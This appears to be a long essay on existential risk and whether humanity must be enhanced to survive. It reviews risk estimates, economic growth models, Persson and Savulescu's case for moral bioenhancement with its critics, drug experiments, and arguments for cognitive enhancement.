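Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If that risk recurred in every century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 5/6, or 83 per cent, after one century, (5/6)^5, or about 40 per cent, after five, and (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, after ten. Smaller risks also become serious if they continue long enough:

| Time | *r* = one in six | *r* = 1% | *r* = 0.01% |
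|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 40% | 95% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 years | 16% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 years | about 1 in 80 million | 37% | 99% |
| 1 billion years | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |

Ord's estimate covers only this century. He does not assume that the risk will stay constant, and he hopes that humanity will reduce it. If the risk starts at one in six and then halves every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe, however long humanity lasts, is about 70 per cent. This result differs from the constant-risk case, which starts with the same risk this century, because halving risks add up to a finite total over all future centuries and constant risks do not.

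The starting figure is also uncertain. In 2013 Bostrom called estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century fairly typical among people who had studied the question, but stressed that they depend heavily on subjective judgement. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, or about 7 per cent a century. Bostrom suspects that such figures may be too high, because scholars who expect disaster are more likely to write books about it.

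### What nature alone would do

The risk of extinction from natural hazards can be estimated more firmly, because humanity has already lived with them for a long time. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1 in 14,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of survival would be one in ten, so a rate above that is unlikely but not absurd. If they count the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, this one-in-ten limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

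One objection to this calculation is that only survivors can make it. If intelligent observers always needed about 200,000 years to appear, they would always find a long record behind them, however dangerous their planet was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, where the step to scientific observation happens by chance, the bias at most doubles the limits. This is because on a very dangerous planet, the few species that reached that step would have done so early and would see a short record. The bias becomes severe only if early observers are almost impossible. The researchers find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than a hundred thousand years before they became widespread in Europe.

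At a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have about an 89 per cent chance of lasting another ten thousand years. Natural risks are therefore no reason to think that an unmodified humanity is doomed within that time. But the limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so they don't cover nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily these risks could be higher. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks.

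Natural hazards do matter over a billion years, which is roughly how long the Earth has before the Sun makes it too hot to live on. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. At that rate, about thirty more would occur while the Earth is still habitable. People might prevent or survive many of them, but they could hardly do so while staying as they are.

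### Whether growth shortens the danger

If today's technology already carries some risk, stopping technological progress now means living with that risk forever. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a model on this observation in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In the simplest version, the risk at any moment depends only on the level of technology. The total risk is then the risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels, so faster progress reduces the total by shortening the time at each level.

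Suppose that humanity must pass through a stage with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe per century before it reaches a safe one. If the stage takes two centuries, 81 per cent of such worlds get through. If growth is twice as fast, the stage takes one century and 90 per cent get through. If growth stops halfway, the risk continues and no world survives for ever. This assumes that a safe stage lies ahead. Without one, catastrophe happens eventually at any rate of growth, though faster growth may bring it forward. Going back to simpler technology would not help for long unless people stayed there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924, after which people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and industrial pollution of the past century again.

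Why expect a safe stage at all? Their answer is that safety is a luxury, and richer people buy more of it. In the fuller model a planner decides what share *x* of possible consumption people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying for early detection of pandemics. With *A* as the level of technology and *k* a constant, the yearly risk is

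*k* · *A*^α · *x*^β, where β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Better technology raises the risk if policy stays the same. But because β is larger than α, a society can always reduce the risk by keeping consumption where it is and spending all its new capacity on safety. In the simulation, where α = 1 and β = 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if people consume everything, but halves it if they consume no more than before.

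At first the planner spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly, and the risk rises. Later, when people are richer and have more to lose, she gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the risk falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Humanity has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, which formally requires a parameter γ above 1. The authors take 1.5 as a standard estimate. In the simulation, the risk is about 0.1 per cent a year today, peaks around twenty-five years from now and then declines, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 65 per cent is not a forecast, because the authors chose some of the values to make the illustration clear.

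The conclusion depends heavily on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that policy is optimal. They note that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) argue that the actual policy response to existential risk is far from optimal. They also consider a case where acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero, because dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The effect of acceleration is also ambiguous if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than from having made them, a possibility that matters more when the discovery is enhancement itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if economic growth adds a great deal of risk and research soon yields less and less. In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total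 risk is typically above zero, and may easily be high.

Stagnation looks less bad to anyone who would accept a long future rather than an endless one. A society that stopped advancing at a level where its risk of perishing was 0.01 per cent per century would be certain to perish eventually, but it would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand years. However, it would be difficult to find such a level and stay there.

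### Is there a time of perils?

The hope that the present danger is temporary is called the *time of perils* hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that its defenders have given good enough reasons for it. He also argues that high existential risk tends to weaken the case that reducing it is enormously valuable, although people who think the risk is very high usually see it as strengthening that case.

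If every century carries the same risk, removing all of this century's risk and leaving later centuries unchanged adds one century, on average, to humanity's future. At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the average number of centuries humanity can expect to complete rises from four to five. At 1 per cent, it rises from 99 to 100. An extra century is a great deal, but far less than the vast future that is supposed to be at stake. To think that reducing this century's risk could secure that vast future, one has to believe that the risk is high now and will soon become very low.

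The risk after a time of perils would have to be lower than "very low" might suggest. If humanity faces Ord's one-in-six risk per century for two centuries, then a risk of 0.01 per cent a century for ten thousand years, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 69 per cent. If the later risk is 1 per cent a century, which is still far below Ord's figure for our own century, the chance is only 25 per cent. Anyone who appeals to a time of perils therefore has to explain why the risk would fall at least a hundredfold and stay that low.

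Bostrom offers several reasons to expect the risk of extinction to fall over time. If there were self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet could not kill everyone. The most dangerous technologies may all arrive within a few centuries, so a civilisation that survived them would have few new ones left to face. And a superintelligence, if people survived its creation, could plan for dangers that people overlook. These reasons vary in strength. Colonies protect against an asteroid or a plague, but much less against a hostile power able to travel between them. The second reason holds only if known technologies become harmless, but a recipe for a lethal virus stays dangerous for as long as anyone can follow it.

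Thorstad judges that arguments for a time of perils which don't appeal to artificial intelligence are too weak to support the kind of drop in risk that is needed. He also criticised an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. They accept that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence, but present their model as an economic reason to believe it and think it withstands his criticism. They have shown how risk *could* fall under sensible policy, but whether it will fall depends on how sensible policy turns out to be, and the model assumes that it will be sensible.

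Thorstad's doubts do not support leaving humanity as it is. If risk will not fall whatever people do, humanity has poor prospects with or without enhancement. An advocate of enhancement has to believe that the risk can be reduced, and then show that only enhancement can reduce it.

### From a changed situation to changed people

Even if all these arguments succeed, and humanity will either die out or reach a posthuman condition, that condition need not involve altered people. Advances such as faster vaccines, better detection of new diseases, safer reactors or a more stable peace could lower *r* without changing anyone's body or brain.

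In the growth model, for example, people are as impatient and as fond of consumption at the end as at the beginning. They become safer because growing richer leads them to choose differently with the same desires. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a permanent proportional rise in the level of technology affects safety policy in much the same way as a proportional fall in the planner's impatience. A drug that made people half as impatient would therefore affect safety policy roughly as doubling the level of technology would. If the model is right, changing people's motives would help, but ordinary wealth could have the same effect. Supporters of enhancement have to reply that human defects will keep real governments from behaving like the planner, and that claim needs its own evidence.

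The long-run argument supports a prediction that some people will be altered. If enhancement becomes possible, humanity can stay unenhanced only by continuing to refuse it, which faces the same problems as any other attempt to give up a technology permanently. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each century that some group adopts enhancement and nobody stops them. Over ten thousand years, the chance of this happening at least once is 63 per cent. But this would not be evidence that the group needed enhancement to survive.

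Human nature also changes when nobody interferes with it. Bostrom points out that our instincts about having children are poorly suited to reproduction in modern conditions. If those conditions lasted, natural selection would gradually favour people who disliked contraception and wanted large families. Culture could bring about a shift towards large families faster. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, whose women bore nine children each on average. Keeping human nature as it is for a hundred thousand years might itself require genetic technology or strict control over who has children.

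How much humanity needs to change depends on the period considered. These arguments do very little to show that it needs to change over the next century. Even on Ord's estimate, humanity has about a five in six chance of avoiding catastrophe in that time, and most of that chance presumably lies in futures where people are much as they are today. Some people may still want to improve the odds through enhancement, but that supports only the claim that enhancement is the best bet, not that it is necessary.

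If the present risk is anywhere near Ord's figure of one in six per century, something has to change for humanity to last ten thousand years. For an even chance of lasting that long, the risk must average no more than about 0.7 per cent per century, about twenty-four times less than Ord's figure. Better technology and institutions might achieve this. Whether people as they are could build such institutions, and keep them working for four hundred generations, depends on human character and intelligence and can't be settled by a formula for accumulated risk.

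Over *a billion years*, an even chance of survival requires an average risk of about one in 14 million per century, and after that the Earth becomes uninhabitable. It is very hard to believe that anything like the present human situation could be that safe for so long, so a posthuman condition, in Bostrom's broad sense, looks close to a requirement. Altered bodies and brains still don't look strictly necessary, since ordinary people might live in many well-defended settlements and use machines to watch for danger. But a billion years is about five hundred times as long as the genus *Homo* has existed, and natural selection would probably have turned their descendants into something else long before the end, even if nobody chose it.

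## The argument that people must be made morally better to survive

Dangerous technology does harm only when someone misuses it or makes a mistake with it, so one way to lower the risk is to change the people who hold it. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that humanity will probably have to try this. They think people are not morally good enough for the technology they now have, and that schools, laws and good examples won't improve them in time. They want research into moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or devices that strengthen moral motives, most importantly altruism and a sense of justice.

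They set out the case in a 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement and extended it in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). By 2014, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, had 85 articles to include in a review of the reasons for and against the idea. The paper and the book together give this argument:

1. It is easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
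2. Technology is putting catastrophic harm within reach of more and more people.
3. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future.
4. Liberal democracies correct these biases poorly, because voters share them.
5. Moral education works too slowly to keep up with technology.
6. So people should look for biological ways to improve moral motives, and use them when researchers find them.

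The argument covers two different dangers. A terrorist with an engineered virus is dangerous because of what he wants. Climate change gets worse because many fairly decent people prefer their own comfort to the welfare of strangers and people not yet born. A treatment that made the average person a little kinder might do a lot to slow climate change but nothing to stop the terrorist.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

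Anyone driving through a crowded city could kill several people by steering into them, but may never be in a position to save as many. Persson and Savulescu (2011) use this example in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* to explain their first premise. To save a life, someone has to be present when it is in danger and able to remove the danger, which happens rarely, while opportunities to kill are almost always available.

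John Harris, a philosopher at Manchester and one of Persson and Savulescu's most persistent critics, finds the premise absurd. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight with 290 people on board. Schuringa probably saved far more lives in a few moments than most murderers ever take. Persson and Savulescu reply that such rescues do happen, but that people don't often get the chance to make them. They argue similarly that a person in a rich country could save perhaps 1,350 lives by giving to the best aid agencies, but only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the agencies.

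They also have an argument that would hold even if killing and saving were equally easy. A human life depends on countless conditions. Removing one of them ends the life and all the good it would have contained, but restoring one doesn't secure the others, so the person may still die tomorrow of something else. The same is true on a larger scale. Someone could cause what they call *Ultimate Harm*, making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, but nobody could guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

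This is convincing as a general point, but survival depends on the narrower question of whether attackers have the advantage over defenders when they use weapons that could end civilisation. The examples of cars and guns don't help much in answering that, and neither do some of the larger ones. Persson and Savulescu imagine a terrorist hiding dirty bombs in twenty megacities, but dirty bombs only scatter radioactive material, and even twenty wouldn't end civilisation. They also imagine people releasing smallpox at every major airport. That would be far worse, but the attackers would have to steal the virus and recruit accomplices around the world, which a lone fanatic couldn't easily do.

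The second premise is Persson and Savulescu's forecast that this century "perhaps millions" of people will gain the power to destroy life on Earth, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They don't explain where the figure comes from, although the strength of the argument depends on it.

### Motives suited to small groups

For most of human history, people lived in societies small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu infer from evolutionary biology and psychology that our moral feelings are adapted to those conditions. They accept that people have a sense of justice, but think it is largely limited to their own group, and they cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's view that morality grew out of hostility to outsiders. By one figure they cite, a third of young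 men in pre-industrial societies died in fights with other men.

Persson and Savulescu also cite Steven Pinker's estimate that two billion people would have died in the wars of the twentieth century, instead of 100 million, if those wars had killed the same share of the population as typical tribal wars. This twentyfold improvement happened without drugs or gene editing. They accept that there has been progress but reply that weapons are now so powerful that one outbreak of violence could kill everyone. That is a fair answer if the worry is nuclear war. But the progress they accept weakens their claim that there has been little moral improvement since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, because people behave much better even if their motives are the same.

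*Unfit for the Future* adds that democracy does little to correct these motives. Politicians need votes, and most voters care more about their own next few years than about distant strangers or future generations. A party that asked voters to consume much less for the sake of either group would usually lose.

They think education fails because most people already know a good deal about what they ought to do, but often don't want to do it enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism or fear of outsiders. Philosophers call this weakness of will. If the problem is motivation, teaching people more about right and wrong won't be enough to solve it.

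### Necessary, or only urgent?

Persson and Savulescu have made claims of different strengths. In 2008 they wrote that some people are bound to want to cause mass harm "unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced". The only alternatives they mentioned were a drastic reduction in population and mass genetic screening, and they saw no morally acceptable way to make either effective enough. They later confirmed that they meant moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger but may not be sufficient, because negligence and incompetence can also cause disasters.

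Elsewhere Persson and Savulescu are more cautious. In 2011 they called traditional moral education "probably" insufficient, and said that if cognitive means turned out to work after all, so much the better. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they claimed only that moral bioenhancement "may be necessary". They maintain throughout that research is urgent, which is much easier to defend. If there were a one in ten chance that humanity could not survive without moral bioenhancement, it would be reasonable to spend money finding out whether it works.

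Persson and Savulescu also admit that the techniques are not imminent and may well arrive too late. This creates a difficulty for the claim that they are necessary, because if they are fifty years away, humanity has to survive that long without them, and whatever protects it until then might keep working afterwards. Persson and Savulescu can reply that the danger will grow as more people gain access to the weapons, but then they need some idea of how fast it will grow.

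Their 2008 paper concluded that scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse" until moral enhancement arrives, and that cognitive enhancement adds to the problem by speeding science up. Harris took them to mean that people should pause cognitive enhancement, which would delay life-saving discoveries. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out that a delay would also hold up moral enhancement, since scientists don't yet know how to do it. Persson and Savulescu deny that they recommended waiting. They want research into both kinds of enhancement, though they think technological progress has been bad on balance since people acquired the means of Ultimate Harm, and will stay so until people can handle those means responsibly.

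### The rare dangerous person

A simple calculation shows how much moral enhancement would have to achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people could each destroy civilisation, and that on average each has a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is about

1,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/100,

or 1 per cent, which adds up to 63 per cent over a century.

The average could describe two very different populations. Everyone might carry the same tiny risk, because anybody can have a breakdown. Or 990,000 of them might be harmless, while the other 10,000 each have a one in a million chance of doing it. The yearly risk is 1 per cent in both cases, but enhancement could remove nearly all of it in one and none in the other:

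| Who takes the treatment | Yearly risk | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 63% |
| 99% of people, chosen at random, and it works completely | 0.01% | 1% |
| 99% of people, but all 10,000 dangerous ones refuse | 1% | 63% |
| 99% of people, including half of the dangerous ones | 0.5% | 39% |
| Everyone, and it removes 90% of each person's risk | 0.1% | about 10% |

Dangerous people would probably refuse moral enhancement more often than others. A man who wants to kill everyone has no reason to take a pill that would stop him wanting it, and a man who thinks God has commanded him to do it would probably see the pill as a temptation. A programme could therefore reach 99 per cent of the population and make the world much kinder without changing the chance of catastrophe.

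Even the best result in the table might not last. If the number of people able to destroy civilisation doubled every decade, a hundredfold reduction in risk would disappear in less than seventy years. Moral enhancement also does little about honest mistakes. If half of the original 1 per cent annual risk came from careless but well-meaning scientists, making everyone perfectly benevolent would still leave 0.5 per cent a year.

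By the same calculation, if governments could reduce the number of people with access to the weapons from a million to 10,000, chosen without regard to character, the yearly risk would also fall to 0.01 per cent, and nobody's motives would have to change. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers surveillance and stronger government as responses to a similar problem.

### What the drugs do

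The best-known experiments use citalopram, a common antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) describes a double-blind trial that compared citalopram with a placebo and with atomoxetine, a drug that acts on noradrenaline, in the same healthy volunteers (24 of them, according to the medical publisher NEJM). The volunteers judged dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. On citalopram they were less likely to approve of the killing, but only when it was emotionally vivid, as when someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

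The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. They rejected fewer unfair offers when they were on citalopram.

It is hard to say whether this is moral improvement. Anyone who thinks it right to sacrifice one person to save five will conclude that citalopram made the volunteers' judgement worse. Rejecting an unfair offer hurts the other player, but it also punishes unfairness, so the drug might have made people more reluctant to harm others but less willing to enforce justice. Persson and Savulescu want both more altruism and a stronger sense of justice, and the same drug might not provide both.

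The effect also depended on how empathetic the volunteers were. Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, report that the drug had almost no effect on the moral judgements of people with low empathy scores, and that people with high scores accounted for nearly all of the average change. With so few volunteers this is weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for preventing catastrophe this way. The drug would do most for people who already hate hurting others, and might not make callous people any less dangerous, even with daily use.

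A larger experiment used real decisions about pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 volunteers a single dose of citalopram or a placebo. Each made 172 choices between money for themselves and mildly painful electric shocks to either themselves or an anonymous stranger, and the computer picked one choice at the end and carried it out. Citalopram raised the price people put on a shock to the stranger from 44p to 73p, but it also raised the price they put on a shock to themselves from 35p to 60p. The drug made them more averse to pain in general, but didn't make them care more about other people's pain relative to their own.

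In a second group of 86 people, some took levodopa, which raises dopamine, and the others took a placebo. People on the placebo were more reluctant to shock the stranger than themselves. People on levodopa showed no such difference, and they gave the stranger ten more shocks on average than people on the placebo. So drugs can apparently also make people's choices less altruistic.

Harris and the bioethicist Sarah Chan have asked whether Schuringa would still have tackled the bomber if a drug had made him averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the citalopram evidence at the time concerned hypothetical harm to innocent people, and that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, not because they thought it wrong to stop the bomber. The paper is right about that evidence, but the 2015 result gives Harris's worry new support, because a passenger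 who minds his own pain more has another reason not to intervene.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked like a better candidate. In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005), Kosfeld and colleagues had people play a game in which they could hand money to a stranger who might not pay it back. Of the 29 investors who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with 677 people, following a plan registered in advance, and found no overall effect on trust.

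Even if oxytocin works, it may strengthen the wrong loyalties. De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who took it became more trusting and cooperative towards their own group, and more willing to defend it by acting against a rival group. Those experiments were also fairly small, so the result is tentative. But Persson and Savulescu think people already care too much about their own group, and a drug that increased this bias would make the problem worse.

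The clearest existing treatment that advocates of moral enhancement can point to is hormonal castration, which reduces the sex drive of paedophiles and so the risk that they will abuse children. It works because the crime depends on a drive that hormones strongly affect. Nobody has found a similar treatment for the wish to destroy civilisation.

They also suggest making men more like women, or more like the men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. They take the difference between the sexes as evidence that altruism has a biological basis, though upbringing might explain part of the difference. Suppose that men commit nine murders in ten, and that a treatment makes them no more murderous than women. Murders would fall by four-fifths. That would be a great achievement, but the same cut in the earlier example would still leave a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, or 18 per cent over a century.

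Later reviews do not suggest that a treatment is close. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, finds a polarised debate with no agreement even on which features a treatment should have. Some researchers have become interested in psychedelic drugs, but *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review, covers the ethics of using them, not how well they work. The serotonin and dopamine experiments used healthy volunteers, but preventing catastrophe would depend on changing people very unlike them.

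### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection draws on *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that goodness must be chosen. Someone who can't do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also remove virtue. He also doubts that any drug could weaken bad emotions and leave good ones alone. Hatred of a race and hatred of a man who tortures children are both strong aversions, and a decent person needs to be capable of the second.

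Persson and Savulescu answer the first point by considering both views of free will. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that causes them to do what they think right more often doesn't make them less free. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can be completely effective while they remain free. Either way, an enhanced person would refuse to commit murder for the same reasons a very good person does now, and we don't think very good people lack free will.

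*Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, distinguishes giving someone a powerful new desire from weakening a bias or temptation that keeps her from acting on her own judgement. The new desire might restrict her freedom, but it is hard to see how losing the temptation would. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks that even if a treatment takes away some freedom, Harris still has to explain why that freedom matters more than people behaving well. That would be very hard to explain for the freedom to release a plague.

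The political version of the objection is harder to answer. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow worries about the power that people who could alter others' motives would have over them. A person at the mercy of a kind master is still not free, and the same might be true of citizens whose government controls their moral feelings, even if it has so far used that control well. Sparrow also notes that if any drug that makes people behave more nicely is a moral enhancer, then so are alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana.

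### Improving without biological change

Harris does not think people are good enough as they are. He thinks the proven ways of improving them are upbringing, education and wide reading, perhaps with help from cognitive enhancement. His main example is racism, which usually rests on false beliefs that evidence can correct. It has declined dramatically over the past century through education, public disapproval and law.

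Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps but think hostility to outsiders often survives beneath the surface. In the 1990s it led to mass killing in Yugoslavia and Rwanda. They also ask how knowledge could cure weakness of will in people who already know what they should do. These points are a good reply to the idea that improving cognition is enough, but they don't show that the remedy has to be biological. Laws and habits can stop people acting on bad motives without removing the motives, and Harris says racist behaviour matters more than racist belief.

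In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell question the premise that our evolved morality is fit only for small groups. They think it is flexible. People become suspicious of outsiders when they see signs of disease, scarcity or attack, but extend their concern much further when they feel secure. The abolition of slavery and the growth of women's rights happened far too fast for genetic change to explain them. So if we want people to be less tribal, we should make their lives safer and their institutions fairer.

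Persson and Savulescu's own remark that hatred flares up when resources become scarce fits this account well. But it also shows a weakness in relying on social progress, because a war or famine would make people less generous just when cooperation mattered most. A biological change might hold up better. Buchanan and Powell's account is also less useful against a few malicious people than against widespread selfishness, since even a very secure and tolerant society can produce a mass murderer.

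### Flawed people designing better ones

If people are morally unfit to manage dangerous technology, they may also be unfit to manage moral bioenhancement. *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014), a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, which Savulescu directed, makes this argument. If governments write the rules before anyone is enhanced, the rules will reflect the defects that enhancement is supposed to cure, but if they enhance people first, they do it without proper rules.

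A partial reply is that imperfect people have written good constitutions, and imperfect parents sometimes raise children who are better than they are. A programme could start with small, reversible changes and let the people who had benefited help to plan the next step. This might work if the early changes were improvements. But if they only made people more obedient or more loyal to their country, those people might not notice the mistake.

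A worldwide programme would also need rival governments to trust each other, agree on a treatment and apply it honestly to their own soldiers and leaders. If they can do that, they can probably also agree to control dangerous viruses and nuclear material. Persson and Savulescu could reply that cooperating once is easier than keeping up treaties for centuries. But a drug would have to be given to every new generation. Only something like a heritable genetic change would come close to a single act of cooperation, and it would be very hard to undo.

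### Compulsory and covert programmes

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu thought there were strong reasons to make safe moral enhancements compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because "those who should take them are least likely to be inclined to use them" (quoted in Rakić and Ćirković, 2016, *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*). In later work, Persson and Savulescu neither endorse nor reject compulsory enhancement, according to Rakić and Ćirković.

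The change they want is fairly modest, because giving ordinary people motives more like those of the best people alive today is well within the present human range. But almost everyone would have to change, and compulsion would have to work far better than it does in public health. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because a virus dies out when too few people can catch it. Moral enhancement offers no such protection, because one untreated person who is able and willing to destroy civilisation remains just as dangerous however many others are treated.

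The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argued in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019) that if a compulsory programme is justified, the authorities should run it without telling the public. He treats it as a matter of public health, and thinks a secret programme would serve values such as liberty, equality and utility better than an open one. He reasons that people who don't know about the treatment can't resist it, so nobody has to force them, and they can go on with their lives much as before.

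Secrecy would make the drug harder to refuse, since a fanatic can't avoid a drug that he doesn't know is in the water. But thousands of chemists, officials and doctors across nearly every country would have to keep the secret for as long as the danger lasted. Once it came out, the people most determined to avoid the drug would find other water, and many others would stop trusting doctors and governments. A secret programme is also very hard to correct. If the drug made people timid or blindly loyal, they couldn't complain about a treatment they didn't know about, and only the people running the programme could decide to stop it.

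### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) imagines a more complete form of control, a supercomputer called the God Machine that monitors everybody's thoughts. When someone is about to decide on murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Savulescu and Persson don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to test whether preventing terrible acts is worth some loss of freedom, and they think it clearly is. They suggest an elected assembly could review its rules, though the machine would stop the assembly from ever permitting acts such as the torture of innocent people.

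In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) objects that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you lose the freedom to travel abroad even if you never try to. Similarly, if a dying woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her illness becomes unbearable, and the machine replaces them with sugar, she loses the power to choose when she dies, even if she never finds out. Harris also fears that a machine able to make moral judgements would reach its own conclusions. It might decide that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people astray, and arrange for all future children to be born without them.

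He adds that his opponents have changed their position. In 2008 they wanted enhancement on a scale that would *ensure* nobody caused a catastrophe, but they now talk about improving people's motivation, and they admit that the God Machine is not a moral enhancement. They can consistently support both, but the difference matters a great deal in practice, because stronger moral motives reduce the chance that a person will do something terrible, while the machine would in principle reduce it to zero, even for people who refused every treatment.

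The God Machine is therefore an awkward example for anyone who thinks humanity must become morally better to survive. It doesn't enhance any human capacity, and people under its control could be as cruel as they are now until the moment they made a decision. If such a machine were possible, it would protect a morally unenhanced humanity from deliberate destruction, but many would find the sacrifice unacceptable.

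### Between extinction and totalitarianism

Rakić and Ćirković believe that humanity is heading towards one of three futures: extinction, totalitarian rule, or a world of morally enhanced "post-persons". They think the usual ways of reducing existential risk require strong global surveillance and coordination, especially when a few people in a basement laboratory could create a new pathogen. Better surveillance technology could also make a future tyranny much more stable than past ones. They consider voluntary moral enhancement the only acceptable choice.

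Rakić and Ćirković want moral enhancement to give people a longer-term outlook and more respect for one another's freedom. Their post-persons would have a higher moral status than we do, mainly because they would consistently act on what they believed to be right. How such beings would treat ordinary humans is a serious question. Rakić and Ćirković do not think that humanity's survival justifies every sacrifice. They consider compulsory enhancement a step towards totalitarianism and call the God Machine a "police machine". They even count threats to freedom as existential risks, which stretches the term, since a society can usually recover freedoms it has lost.

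Voluntary enhancement avoids most of the political objections, but it does least about the people in the basement laboratory, because they would not volunteer. Rakić and Ćirković say only that enhancement might make catastrophe much less likely, and it could do so indirectly. Enhanced citizens might vote for better pandemic defences, accept higher taxes to limit climate change and be more willing to report a friend who was ordering suspicious chemicals. But these benefits would come from better policies and greater vigilance, and the three futures leave out the possibility that an unenhanced society might manage some of them too.

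A compromise between voluntary and compulsory enhancement is to require treatment only for certain kinds of work, such as handling the most dangerous viruses. This would affect far fewer people than requiring it of everyone, and anyone could avoid it by choosing a different career. But it would work only if nobody could get the viruses without a licence, and in that case licensing would already have removed much of the danger.

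## The argument that people must be made more intelligent to survive

Even very kind people could misjudge how easily an altered virus spreads, or overlook a slow danger until nobody could stop it, so some writers think survival depends on greater intelligence. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humanity will face some dangers that it can survive only if somebody notices them and works out what to do.
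2. At least one of these dangers is too hard for people with their present minds, in the time they will have.
3. More intelligent people would solve it in time.
4. Nothing else would, including better schools, bigger research teams and computers.
5. So humanity needs more intelligent people to survive.

A danger can be too hard to understand because it has too many interacting parts for any one person to follow, or because human brains can't form the necessary ideas. Ordinary remedies often work against the first kind. No engineer understands every part of an airliner, but thousands of engineers with computers and written records can design one that flies. The second kind would make the best case for premise 4, because adding more human minds wouldn't help if none could grasp the danger even in principle.

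### Dangers nobody could imagine

Émile Torres, a philosopher who then wrote as Phil Torres, made this case in a 2018 article for Slate. Torres suggests that humanity may be in great danger right now but able to discover it only by understanding a particular theory. If that theory depends on a concept that human brains can't form, nobody will ever see the danger or plan for it. Radical cognitive enhancement might let people form the concept.

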